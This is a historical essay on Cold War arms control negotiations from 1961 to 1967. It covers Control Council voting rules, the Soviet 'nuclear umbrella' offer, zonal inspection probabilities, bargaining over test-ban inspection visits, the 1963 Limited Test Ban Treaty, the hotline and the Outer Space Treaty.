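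For example, on a council of fifteen, five from each group, ten votes would move the programme to its next stage. The communist and neutral members together could outvote the West. The five Western members could block the decision if one neutral joined them, but the United States could not block it alone. The draft also had no provision for what would happen if the fifteen months ran out before the council reached a decision, so the conflict between deadline and decision in principle 4 remained in the treaty text.

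The American outline of April gave more power to a government that doubted whether disarmament should move to its next stage. At the end of a stage, any permanent member of the Control Council could declare that the conditions for moving on did not exist and have the stage extended by up to three months. If a permanent member still objected after that, the question would go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto the move.

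On 8 August the United States replaced this procedure. The new rule required approval by two thirds of the Control Council, "including at least the United States and the Soviet Union", to move to the next stage. Britain, France and China could no longer stop the programme on their own, but the United States and the Soviet Union each could. The amendment said that the council should judge "in the light of specified criteria" but did not specify any. Such criteria might have discouraged arbitrary refusals.

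Under the American outline, a state could also have kept the programme from moving past its first stage by refusing to join the treaty, because the second stage could not begin until "all militarily significant States" had joined. The outline did not name these states, but they very likely included France, which was boycotting the committee, and communist China, which had no seat on it.

The dispute over voting could not be settled separately from the dispute over the order of the cuts, because a veto is most useful to a country that still has weapons. The American rule would have let Washington stop after the first stage with its bases intact and 70 per cent of its missiles. From Moscow's point of view, the United States could collect three years of inspection reports and then refuse to close a single base. Under the Soviet programme, a veto after the first stage would have been of little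 use to the United States, since it would already have given up its means of nuclear deterrence.

### The Soviet concessions of 1962

During the summer the Soviet government moved towards the American figures. On 16 July it accepted percentage cuts for conventional arms, with 30 per cent in the first stage and 35 per cent of the original level in the second. These cuts matched the American plan, which halved the remaining 70 per cent in the second stage. On 24 July Gromyko offered a first-stage ceiling of 1.9 million troops, midway between the two sides' figures, and a programme of five years instead of four.

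The two sides agreed on percentages but not on what the cuts would cover. The Americans had applied their first cut to major weapons such as tanks and warships, which inspectors could count fairly easily. The Soviet amendment covered all conventional equipment in military units and depots, including ammunition and transport. A 30 per cent cut in ammunition would have been very hard to verify, especially as the Soviet government had long resisted checks on starting figures.

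The July amendments also included measures to reduce the risk of war, most of them taken from the American outline. Governments would exchange military missions, announce major troop movements and set up rapid communications between their leaders. Moscow added a ban on joint military exercises by two or more states, which would have ended NATO's combined manoeuvres.

These concessions settled much of the argument about quantities, but the Soviet first stage still required the elimination of all nuclear delivery vehicles and foreign bases, which the United States had rejected from the start.

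### The nuclear umbrella

On 21 September 1962 the Soviet Union made its first concession on that point. Gromyko told the General Assembly that the two main powers could each keep "a strictly limited and agreed number" of intercontinental missiles, along with anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles. Each would hold these weapons on its own territory and destroy them by the end of the second stage. He said this answered Western fears that a government might break the treaty by hiding some missiles or aircraft. Diplomats called the retained force a nuclear umbrella.

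The idea made cheating less decisive. A state that hid 200 missiles would have a monopoly if everyone else had destroyed theirs. If each side had openly kept 100, the cheating state would have 300, a large advantage, but it could not attack without risking retaliation from its rival's 100.

Those 100 missiles would have been enough only if they could survive an attack. The Soviet offer allowed only missiles based at home and still abolished bombers, in which the United States led, and submarines, which are much harder to find. Gromyko did not say how many missiles each side could keep. When Western diplomats asked for details in Geneva that November, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that they must first accept the idea in principle. Washington would have had to agree to give up most of its nuclear forces in the first stage before it knew how many missiles it could keep.

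American officials were cautious too. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records a discussion among senior officials before Gromyko's second offer, in 1963. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, saw no reason to abandon the existing American outline for drastic new proposals "without evidence of Soviet interests". But he suggested that better intelligence might allow the United States to relax its inspection terms, and said that a 15 per cent difference either way in the two sides' missile numbers was no longer thought very significant.

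That tolerance depended on large forces. When each side has 1,000 missiles, hiding 15 per cent of them, or 150, matters little, but 150 hidden missiles would outnumber an umbrella of 100. A small retained force would therefore have reduced the danger from cheating, but inspectors would still have had to find most of the hidden missiles.

On 19 September 1963 the Soviet Union extended its offer to let the two powers keep their limited missile forces, with nuclear warheads, until the end of the third stage. The 1962 amendments had required the destruction of all nuclear warheads in the second stage, so the missiles might have lost their warheads before that stage ended. According to Gromyko, Western delegates had liked the nuclear umbrella these missiles would provide but complained that it would end too early. He called their fears largely artificial but said he was ready to address them to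 break the deadlock.

He also accepted international control over the retained missiles and warheads from the start of the second stage. This was a narrow exception to the position Zorin had taken in 1961, when he refused any inspection of weapons that a state was keeping. Inspectors would have counted the missiles each side declared, but they would have had no general right to search for others.

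The offer impressed some governments other than the leaders of the two blocs. A Czechoslovak delegate later reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that New Zealand had said the offer could lead to "a fundamental appraisal of the assumptions" behind the talks. India's delegate told the committee in 1964 that the Soviet changes had widened the area of agreement and that more flexibility could widen it further.

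By then both sides accepted that some nuclear missiles should remain until late in the process, but they still disagreed about how quickly to destroy the rest. Suppose again that one country has 200 missiles and the other 100, and that the umbrella lets each keep 20. Under the Soviet plan, the first country would destroy 180 in the first stage and the second would destroy 80, which would make them equal within eighteen months. Under the American plan, they would destroy 60 and 30 in three years, and the first would still have twice as many.

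Western delegates tried to fit the nuclear umbrella into a programme of gradual cuts. Sir Paul Mason of Britain listed seven points on which he thought the two sides agreed. A delegate who supported the Soviet position told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the list was an attempt to adapt the Soviet proposal to Western policy. He also rejected the claim that keeping an umbrella until the end of disarmament meant accepting the danger of nuclear war until then. That claim was awkward for Moscow, which had always presented the early removal of nuclear weapons as the main merit of its plan.

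### The full treaty gives way to partial measures

The two sides agreed on very little text. By 1 June 1962, after 46 plenary meetings, delegates had accepted a working draft of the preamble, subject to their governments' approval, and the co-chairmen were still drafting the part on general obligations. The preamble contained alternative wordings where the two sides disagreed, starting with the title. The Americans wanted a treaty on disarmament "in a Peaceful World". The co-chairmen put those words in brackets after Zorin objected to them, fearing that they could be used to hold back revolutions and national liberation movements.

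The committee had tried to keep smaller measures from distracting it from the main treaty. Under the working procedure it adopted on 23 March 1962, a separate committee of the whole would discuss those measures, "not to the detriment" of work on general disarmament. The three nuclear powers present, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, discussed a test ban in their own subcommittee.

This arrangement soon weakened. In September 1962 Gromyko complained to the General Assembly that the negotiating machinery was merely "ticking over". When delegates returned to Geneva on 26 November, the acting UN Secretary-General sent the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament a message conveying a recommendation that it give urgent attention to collateral measures, the diplomatic term for partial measures outside the main programme. In 1963 the two subsidiary bodies stopped meeting, and the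 full committee divided its time between general disarmament, collateral measures and the test ban. That September Gromyko joked that Geneva had two fountains, one in the lake and one of speeches in the conference room.

Talks on the full treaty continued in 1964 but had narrowed mainly to delivery vehicles and the umbrella. Several delegations wanted a working group to examine the problem in detail, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament was still arguing about this in September, shortly before it adjourned for the year. The Soviet delegate had said that conditions were "not yet ripe" for such a group and had rejected a Swedish suggestion for a preliminary one. One delegate blamed the impasse on this refusal, which is a fair criticism because Moscow would not let experts work out what its own offer meant. But the United States had not accepted the Soviet condition that the umbrella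 should replace gradual percentage cuts, so a working group would have met without agreed terms.

The attempt to write a full treaty ended gradually. It slowed in the autumn of 1962, revived briefly after the 1963 offer, and had stalled again by September 1964, when other subjects were taking up the time of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Early in 1964, the American delegate William Foster opened a discussion on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, 1964). The United Arab Republic urged the committee to concentrate on the same subject, arguing that it needed an urgent solution. By 1967, according to the United Nations, the committee was giving high priority to a non-proliferation treaty.

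Much of this new agenda came from the two drafts of 1962. The first stage of each included bans on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and the placing of weapons of mass destruction in orbit. After the Soviet amendments of July 1962, both also provided for rapid communications between heads of government. None of these measures required either power to destroy a weapon it already had, so the two governments could take them up without agreeing on whose weapons to destroy first. In 1964 the Secretary-General told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that there was now a partial test ban, a direct link between Moscow and Washington, and a General Assembly resolution against placing nuclear weapons in space.

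## The dispute over inspection and the test ban that avoided it

In September 1961 McCloy and Zorin put off the question of retained forces. It came up again as soon as the Geneva committee discussed inspection, and the committee never settled it. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968) calls it "the principal point of disagreement" throughout the negotiations, but finds the two governments fairly close on the inspectors' other duties. In 1963 the same governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but only after they had agreed to leave out the kind of test that seemed to require inspectors.

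### What inspectors would have seen

| | Soviet plan | American plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | The destruction of delivery vehicles and the closing of foreign bases and missile factories | The destruction of 30 per cent of major weapons, all declared arms factories, and some zones in which to look for undeclared weapons |
| Stage two | The destruction of nuclear weapons and, after the 1963 offer, the missiles each power kept, at their launch pads | Further cuts and more zones |
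| Stage three | The last cuts, then the whole country once it had disarmed | The last cuts and all remaining zones |

Both plans also let inspectors examine missiles and space rockets before launch.

The American outline, which the United Nations circulated, divided each year of the first stage into two parts. Governments would first place the weapons they were giving up in depots under the inspectors' supervision, then destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses. They would also list the location and capacity of every plant that could produce fissile material. The inspectors would have to visit the depots and plants and provide assurance that nobody was keeping or making weapons anywhere else. American delegates explained that they meant "reasonable or adequate assurance", since no system could be foolproof.

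The Soviet draft scrapped far more in the first stage than the American plan did, so it gave inspectors far more destruction to watch, but they could not count the tanks, guns and troops that stayed in service. The American plan also had gaps, and Wainhouse and colleagues point out that its first stage opened none of the places where the United States assembled or stored nuclear warheads.

### The International Disarmament Organization

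Both governments wanted the inspectors to work for an International Disarmament Organization with a General Conference of all parties and a smaller, more powerful Control Council. In the American version, an Administrator would run the inspections under the Council's direction. The Conference would appoint the Administrator on the Council's recommendation, approve the budget and elect the Council's rotating members. Only the Soviet version let the Conference make recommendations to governments.

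The Soviet two-thirds rule applied to both the inspectors' work and the move to a new stage, so six members of a fifteen-member council could have held up either. The American outline opened the treaty only to members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. This excluded communist China, whose membership the second stage probably required.

The Soviet government wanted the organisation only to establish facts. If it found a violation, the Council would promptly tell the UN Security Council, where the violator or an ally might have a veto. The American outline did not cover how to handle violations. Under it, the Council would set up procedures for giving all parties the inspection data, so that each government could judge for itself. Wainhouse and colleagues doubt that any organisation could have punished a major military power, and expect that the other powers would have had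 to decide how to respond, perhaps by suspending the part of the treaty that the violator had broken. If so, the organisation would have been useful mainly for supplying evidence that governments trusted, and its ability to do that would have depended on what its inspectors could see. The Geneva delegates discussed the inspectors' duties at length, but not the structure and powers of the organisation that would employ them.

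### Inspection by zones

The Americans needed a way to look for hidden weapons without opening a whole country at once. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, had suggested sampling. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 April 1962 vol 657 cc131-2W* (1962), a written answer to a British member of parliament, Britain told the Geneva conference on 20 March that the idea held considerable promise. A week later Rusk said the United States was ready to offer detailed plans and proposed a special subcommittee to study them. The Soviet delegation had not responded by the time of the written answer.

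The American outline presented the scheme as an example of what the parties might agree on:

1. Each state divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
2. At the start of each step of disarmament, it declares the total arms and forces in each zone, but not where in the zone they are.
3. Other states choose a zone. The inspected state then reveals the exact locations there, and inspectors search the zone from the air and on the ground.
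4. A zone stays open once inspectors have entered it. The number of open zones grows with the amount of disarmament until, by the end of the third stage, the whole country is open.

Suppose a state has 30 zones and has hidden missiles in three of them, and inspectors open ten zones at random. They miss all the missiles only if all three hiding places are among the 20 closed zones. The chance that the first is closed is 20 in 30. If it is, the chance for the second is 19 in 29, and then 18 in 28 for the third. The chance of opening at least one of the three is therefore

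1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 1 − 6,840 / 24,360, or about 72 per cent.

The result depends on how widely the state has spread its hidden weapons:

| Zones opened, out of 30 | Weapons hidden in 1 zone | In 3 zones | In 6 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 per cent | 43 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 10 | 33 per cent | 72 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 15 | 50 per cent | 89 per cent | 99 per cent |
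| 20 | 67 per cent | 97 per cent | over 99 per cent |

A government would have the best chance of avoiding discovery if it hid everything in one zone, but if inspectors happened to pick that zone, all of it would be exposed.

These figures assume that inspectors always find what is hidden in an open zone. If they have only an even chance of finding the missiles in each hiding place they open, 72 per cent falls to about 43 per cent. The figures also assume that nobody moves the missiles out before the inspectors arrive. The State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, a secret study from the summer of 1962, found that preventing this would take more inspectors than any other task. Guarding every zone boundary was impractical. The group suggested guarding only the chosen zone, stopping traffic out of it for a few hours while aircraft kept watch, and using all the inspectors to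 seal its border before they began to search. It also warned that states might draw zone boundaries to suit themselves, and that nobody had yet tested the methods in the field.

The Soviet government's more basic objection, which Zorin had raised in 1961, was that any check on retained weapons was legalised espionage. Khrushchev also had a practical fear. In July 1962 Ambassador Thompson reported, in a cable quoted by the State Department, that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles".

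Zonal inspection partly addressed that fear. If a state had spread its missiles evenly, opening ten of 30 zones would reveal the positions of only a third of them. But Soviet officials could have made a stronger objection than espionage. The scheme required a state to declare each zone's totals in advance and let its rivals choose which zones to open. If most of a small missile force stood in four zones, the declaration would show which four, and an enemy could ask to open those first and learn where to aim. Drawing zones by lot would have reduced this danger, but it would also have stopped inspectors from following up suspicions.

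The study group also thought that American intelligence could probably check declarations of strategic aircraft, fixed missile sites and missile submarines without inspectors. It was much less confident about counting mobile launchers or the missiles themselves. If the group was right, inspectors would have told Washington less about fixed Soviet missile sites than Khrushchev feared. They would have been most useful for finding spare missiles and mobile launchers, which were also the easiest weapons to drive out of a zone.

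### Underground tests and earthquakes

A ban on nuclear tests seemed easier to check than a cut in weapons, because every test sets off an explosion. An explosion in the air sends out sound waves and radio signals and leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders. But distant observers may detect a deep underground explosion only as a tremor, and a seismograph may not show whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it.

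Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified American records to trace the attempt to solve this problem. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit. Even so, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests, and negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

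The scientific agreement lasted only a few months. An Air Force office analysed American underground tests from 1958 and concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. It also reported many more small Soviet earthquakes than earlier estimates had. When the Americans announced these findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion and refused to reopen the experts' report. At a White House meeting a few days later, Secretary of State Dulles conceded that the Soviets would see the change as a breach of faith.

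The new estimates made a comprehensive ban look almost impossible to police. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that inspectors would have to visit the sites of about 1,715 tremors a year. Otherwise, he said, they would have a negligible chance of detecting even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had also worked out that a government could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity, which in theory could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. But even a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and McCloy, then an adviser to the State Department, doubted that anyone could dig one.

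The Air Force office's estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was far too high, as Soviet scientists had argued at the time, but secrecy kept outsiders from checking its work for several years. An American research programme called Vela published better figures in 1962. The Soviet government could then use them to argue that inspectors were unnecessary, while American officials still thought visits were needed to deter cheating.

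In April 1962, Arthur Dean gave the best argument for international monitoring, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1962). He reminded the delegates that Western and Soviet experts had met in December 1959 to review data from national stations and had disagreed even about how to collect it. If each government relied on its own instruments, he argued, rivals could dispute every suspicious event forever. The American mistake supports his point, since an international body with open records might have caught it sooner. The mistake also suggests that Soviet scientists had good reason to distrust figures they could not check.

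### Bargaining over the number of visits

At first the Soviet government wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev proposed instead that the parties agree in advance on a number of visits a year, so that they would not have to vote on each one. He said the number need not be large, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". The following month, American officials discussed 100 visits a year. They reached a lower figure in 1960 by proposing to exempt underground tests below about 20 kilotons.

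| Date | American and British figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 1960 | About 20 a year | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No figure put forward | None |

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the United States originally set the number of inspections it wanted at one for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists said their country had no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American estimates allowed for 100, which would mean 20. Better instruments and data from Vela then let Washington lower the number to between eight and ten.

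Suppose the Soviet scientists were right, and one of 60 unidentified tremors was a secret test. Three visits at random would have a 5 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven visits about 12 per cent. If a government needed five tests to develop a weapon, the chance that inspectors reached at least one would be about 23 per cent with three visits, 47 per cent with seven and 61 per cent with ten. In practice inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, which would improve the odds. But they might reach the right place and still find no proof. In 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection very unlikely to succeed.

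American officials had long accepted that none of the proposed numbers of inspections would make cheating impossible. Dean told the Geneva committee that the aim was a risk of discovery large enough to deter "any rational government". By that standard, four extra visits were useful but hardly decided whether a treaty was safe. McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1963 that the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one.

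Dean refused two or three visits because he thought an inspecting government would always want to keep one in reserve until the end of the year, and any use of the others would start an argument, so it might really have only one. There were also domestic reasons to refuse, since conservative senators demanded an ironclad system and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought further testing essential to American superiority. Brac (1984) writes in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* that the United States agreed to settle for seven visits. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy had authorised his negotiator William Foster to accept five, but the Soviet side would not discuss more than three.

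Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not add a single visit, and that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he admitted that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some grounds for suspicion. In early 1959 Eisenhower had listed getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union as one attraction of a treaty, and in late 1962 the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who was passing military secrets to the West. But the espionage objection was much weaker here than it was for zonal inspection. An inspector would visit one small area after a suspicious tremor, and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the journey there. If three such trips would not have endangered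 the Soviet missile force, it is hard to see how seven would have.

Khrushchev also offered three unmanned seismic stations, which diplomats called "black boxes". Kennedy replied that the proposed sites lay outside the main earthquake areas, so the stations would do little to show which tremors were natural. Kennedy added in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that such stations would still leave some tremors unexplained, so a modest number of visits would remain necessary. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations but did not change his position on the number of visits.

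### The misunderstanding of 1962

Khrushchev seems to have believed that his offer of two or three visits would be enough for an agreement. In his letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, he said that Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that the United States would accept between two and four. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy said he had hoped Moscow would respond to this reduction by raising its own figure.

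The two American accounts of the conversations agree that Dean never offered two to four inspections, but they differ on what Kuznetsov said. The State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1* gives Foster's version, in which Kuznetsov rejected all inspection on 30 October and Dean said the United States had in mind "a small number" without giving a figure. On 7 November Kuznetsov again read out a position that excluded inspections, and Dean gave the figure of eight to ten.

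In Dean's version, Kuznetsov asked in October whether the United States could accept two or three visits by invitation, and Dean answered "emphatically no". In November Kuznetsov read him a memorandum from Khrushchev that set the same limit. Foster may have left this out because the host could veto a visit that required its invitation, so such a visit hardly counts as an inspection. If Dean remembered correctly, the low figure came from Moscow. But he was writing almost four months later, and Burr and Montford report that no American record of the October conversation exists.

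In both versions, Dean spoke of a small number, which a Soviet diplomat who already had two or three in mind could easily have taken as agreement. But according to Foster, a Soviet official named Timerbaev checked the figure with the American interpreter after the November meeting, and the interpreter confirmed that it was eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy six weeks later. Either the correction had not reached him or he preferred the earlier number. The misunderstanding may explain why he thought he had made the decisive concession, but not why he refused to move after Kennedy corrected him.

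### The treaty of August 1963

The negotiators could have avoided inspection much earlier by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Western powers suggested versions of this in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and the Soviet government rejected each one. It made a similar proposal in November 1961, but added an uninspected moratorium on underground tests, which the West rejected. A year later, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighty-Third Meeting* (1962), Dean was still complaining that the Soviet delegation would not consider a partial ban that needed no international verification.

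The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in an agreement, but the talks on inspection visits had failed. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University in Washington, and Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, and a test ban would isolate Beijing as it prepared its first bomb. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he proposed a ban that left out underground tests.

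Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British negotiators, arrived in Moscow in mid-July. They raised a comprehensive ban first, and Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspection visits. When they offered safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising not to eat mice. The negotiators then took less than two weeks to write the limited treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Gromyko also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but Harriman and Hailsham kept it out of the treaty, and the three governments mentioned it only in their communiqué.

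The withdrawal clause was the hardest to negotiate. The Americans wanted to be able to leave if another country, such as China, began testing, and they needed that right to win over the Senate. Gromyko would not accept any mention of nuclear explosions in the clause. The final wording let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty had jeopardised its supreme interests.

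The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It created no control posts or inspectors, because each government could watch for forbidden tests with its own equipment. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost at once. The American position had changed markedly since April 1962, when Dean told the Geneva committee that the sixth of the Agreed Principles, which required international control of every disarmament measure, applied to a test ban without exception. He had also warned that even the full Western control system might miss a test in space, behind the moon or Venus. The treaty banned tests in space anyway, without international control.

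The treaty was easy for rivals to accept because they could check compliance from outside each other's territory and keep developing weapons through underground tests. In July 1962 McNamara had told Kennedy that such a ban would let American underground tests continue without worry about Soviet cheating. But the idea had both features in 1959, when Khrushchev rejected it, so the agreement also required a political change in Moscow.

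The US Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing and better equipment for monitoring other countries. The government also kept ships, aircraft and Pacific test sites ready in case it had to resume tests in the atmosphere. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty gained and lost

The treaty's clearest benefit was to public health. The three powers had carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and more than 200 tests of all kinds in 1961 and 1962. They stopped testing in the atmosphere after the treaty, which more than 100 other countries also signed. A study that American health agencies completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

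France and China did not join the test ban. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out another 22 tests in the atmosphere by 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. American arms control officials had wrongly expected a test ban to put pressure on both countries to stop early. Some of Kennedy's advisers had realized that a new nuclear power could develop a bomb through underground tests alone.

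The treaty fell short of the comprehensive ban that the negotiators had been seeking since 1958. Underground tests cost more, but Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made them routine and so helped the United States and the Soviet Union keep developing nuclear arms. The treaty also made a comprehensive ban much less urgent, because fallout had driven the public campaign against testing and underground tests produced far less of it. Governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and in 2003 the United States and China had still not ratified it.

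### The hotline

On 20 June 1963, six weeks before they signed the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Geneva to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, soon known as the hotline. The American outline of 1962 would have connected the UN Secretary-General as well, but the two governments left him out.

The hotline raised none of the problems that had held up the rest of the programme. Either side could check that it worked by sending a message and waiting for a reply. The equipment did not reveal where either side kept its missiles, and a government that stopped operating its end would lose the use of the line in a crisis.

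## Outer space and non-proliferation: UN resolutions that became treaties

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 both began as principles in UN General Assembly resolutions, whereas the test ban and the hotline came from direct bargaining. The disarmament drafts of 1962 also covered outer space and non-proliferation, but governments were able to pursue these subjects separately.

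### Two conditions for a space ban

For several years both sides said they would ban nuclear weapons in space, but each attached a condition that the other refused. The Western powers wanted inspection. In September 1960, Eisenhower proposed that no state put weapons of mass destruction into orbit and that the United Nations verify every launch (Dembling and Arons, 1967, *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*). The Soviet Union wanted the United States to close the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the agreement, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Western powers thought closing the bases would upset the military balance.

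The Americans were the first to drop their condition, which was inspection. In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister proposed a separate ban without consulting Washington. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes how a committee of US officials advised Kennedy to oppose the ban because it did not provide for inspection. Kennedy asked whether they had considered a declaration that each side would check with its own equipment. He also asked why the United States had to insist on inspection everywhere, "regardless of our own possible interest in declaratory agreements in special cases". The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would set a precedent for arms control without inspection and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. When an American official took the idea to Gromyko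 on 17 October, Gromyko replied that the foreign bases would have to be removed too.

Moscow dropped its own condition eleven months later. On 19 September 1963, six weeks after the signing of the test ban, Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space "here and now". Moscow's reasons are uncertain. Buono points to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to the growing usefulness of Soviet spy satellites, which made Moscow less hostile to American ones. Both governments now had satellites to protect, and a ban limited to weapons would not restrict those satellites.

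An editorial note by the State Department records that Kennedy preferred a General Assembly resolution to an executive agreement because it "would avoid Congressional problems". The United States would make a separate statement in place of a withdrawal clause. American officials also argued about a possible loophole. They had proposed banning "weapons of mass destruction" rather than "nuclear weapons", apparently because the Defense Department wanted to keep the option of orbiting nuclear devices to destroy satellites. Rusk said that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not say so, it should stay out of the arrangement. The Joint Chiefs' representative then agreed.

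The Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963, welcoming the two powers' stated intentions and calling on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. Six weeks later, under the same agenda item on general and complete disarmament, it asked the Geneva committee to resume talks based on the Agreed Principles "with energy and determination". The space resolution led to a treaty in a little over three years, but the disarmament talks stalled again within a year.

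### From the resolutions to the Outer Space Treaty

On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly (1963) adopted resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for activity in space. Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers, regarded it as evidence of customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. They did not think the declaration bound states as a treaty would.

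A declaration soon looked inadequate. Early in 1966 an unmanned Soviet craft landed softly on the Moon, and American officials worried that astronauts might arrive before any treaty ruled out territorial claims. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and the two powers submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 per cent of the text when negotiations opened. Buono attributes this largely to passages that both had taken, sometimes word for word, from earlier agreements on space and Antarctica.

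| Subject | Resolutions of 1963 | Treaty of 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction in space | The Assembly "calls upon all States" to refrain from stationing them | Parties "undertake not to" station them (Article IV) |
| Helping others to station them | States should refrain | Not mentioned |
| Territorial claims | None, by sovereignty, use, occupation "or by any other means" | The same, in almost identical words (Article II) |
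| Private activity in space | States must authorise and supervise it | The same (Article VI) |
| Experiments that could harm others | States must consult first | The same, with a new duty to avoid contamination (Article IX) |
| Bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon | Not mentioned | Banned (Article IV) |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | Not mentioned | Allowed, with conditions (Article XII) |

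The weapons ban changed very little in substance, but a government that put a bomb into orbit would now be breaking the law. The new rules for the Moon followed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which twelve countries, including both powers, had agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica. The treaty did not ban conventional weapons in orbit, an omission that India's delegation called "disastrous".

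The United States had wanted the treaty to cover only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it quickly accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. Two other disputes took until the autumn to resolve. American negotiators wanted access to lunar stations at all times, while the Soviet side would allow visits only "on a basis of reciprocity". The Soviet Union also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one power offer the same facilities to the other. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. Rusk warned Gromyko that on those terms the United States and the Soviet Union might be the only two countries to sign. The Soviet Union eventually dropped its demand on tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocity.

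The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. It needed only five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and entered into force on 10 October. France ratified it in 1970 and China joined in 1983. Under the American disarmament outline of 1962, by contrast, either France or China could probably have held up the second stage by staying out.

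### Checking compliance in orbit and on the Moon

Article XII opens all stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other parties. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting the station's work. The American negotiators feared that a government that never visited anyone else's station could cite reciprocity to refuse all visitors, and the wording does not rule out that reading. But nobody had a station on the Moon in 1967, so the article exposed no secrets and required neither side to give anything up.

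The right to visit does not extend to satellites, although a banned weapon was more likely to be in orbit than on the Moon. To monitor orbit, each government had to rely on national technical means. American officials had concluded in 1963 that their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, but detecting a satellite does not reveal what it carries. Cyrus Vance, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union could orbit a small number of nuclear weapons without American knowledge, but argued that so few would not pose a significant threat.

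The same arithmetic that made hidden missiles so dangerous in a disarmed world supports Vance here. Ten secret bombs in orbit would add 1 per cent to an arsenal of 1,000 missiles, but they would give their owner a monopoly if both sides had abolished their missiles. The treaty could work with weak checks because it left both powers' other nuclear forces in place.

### An unattractive weapon and a Soviet exception

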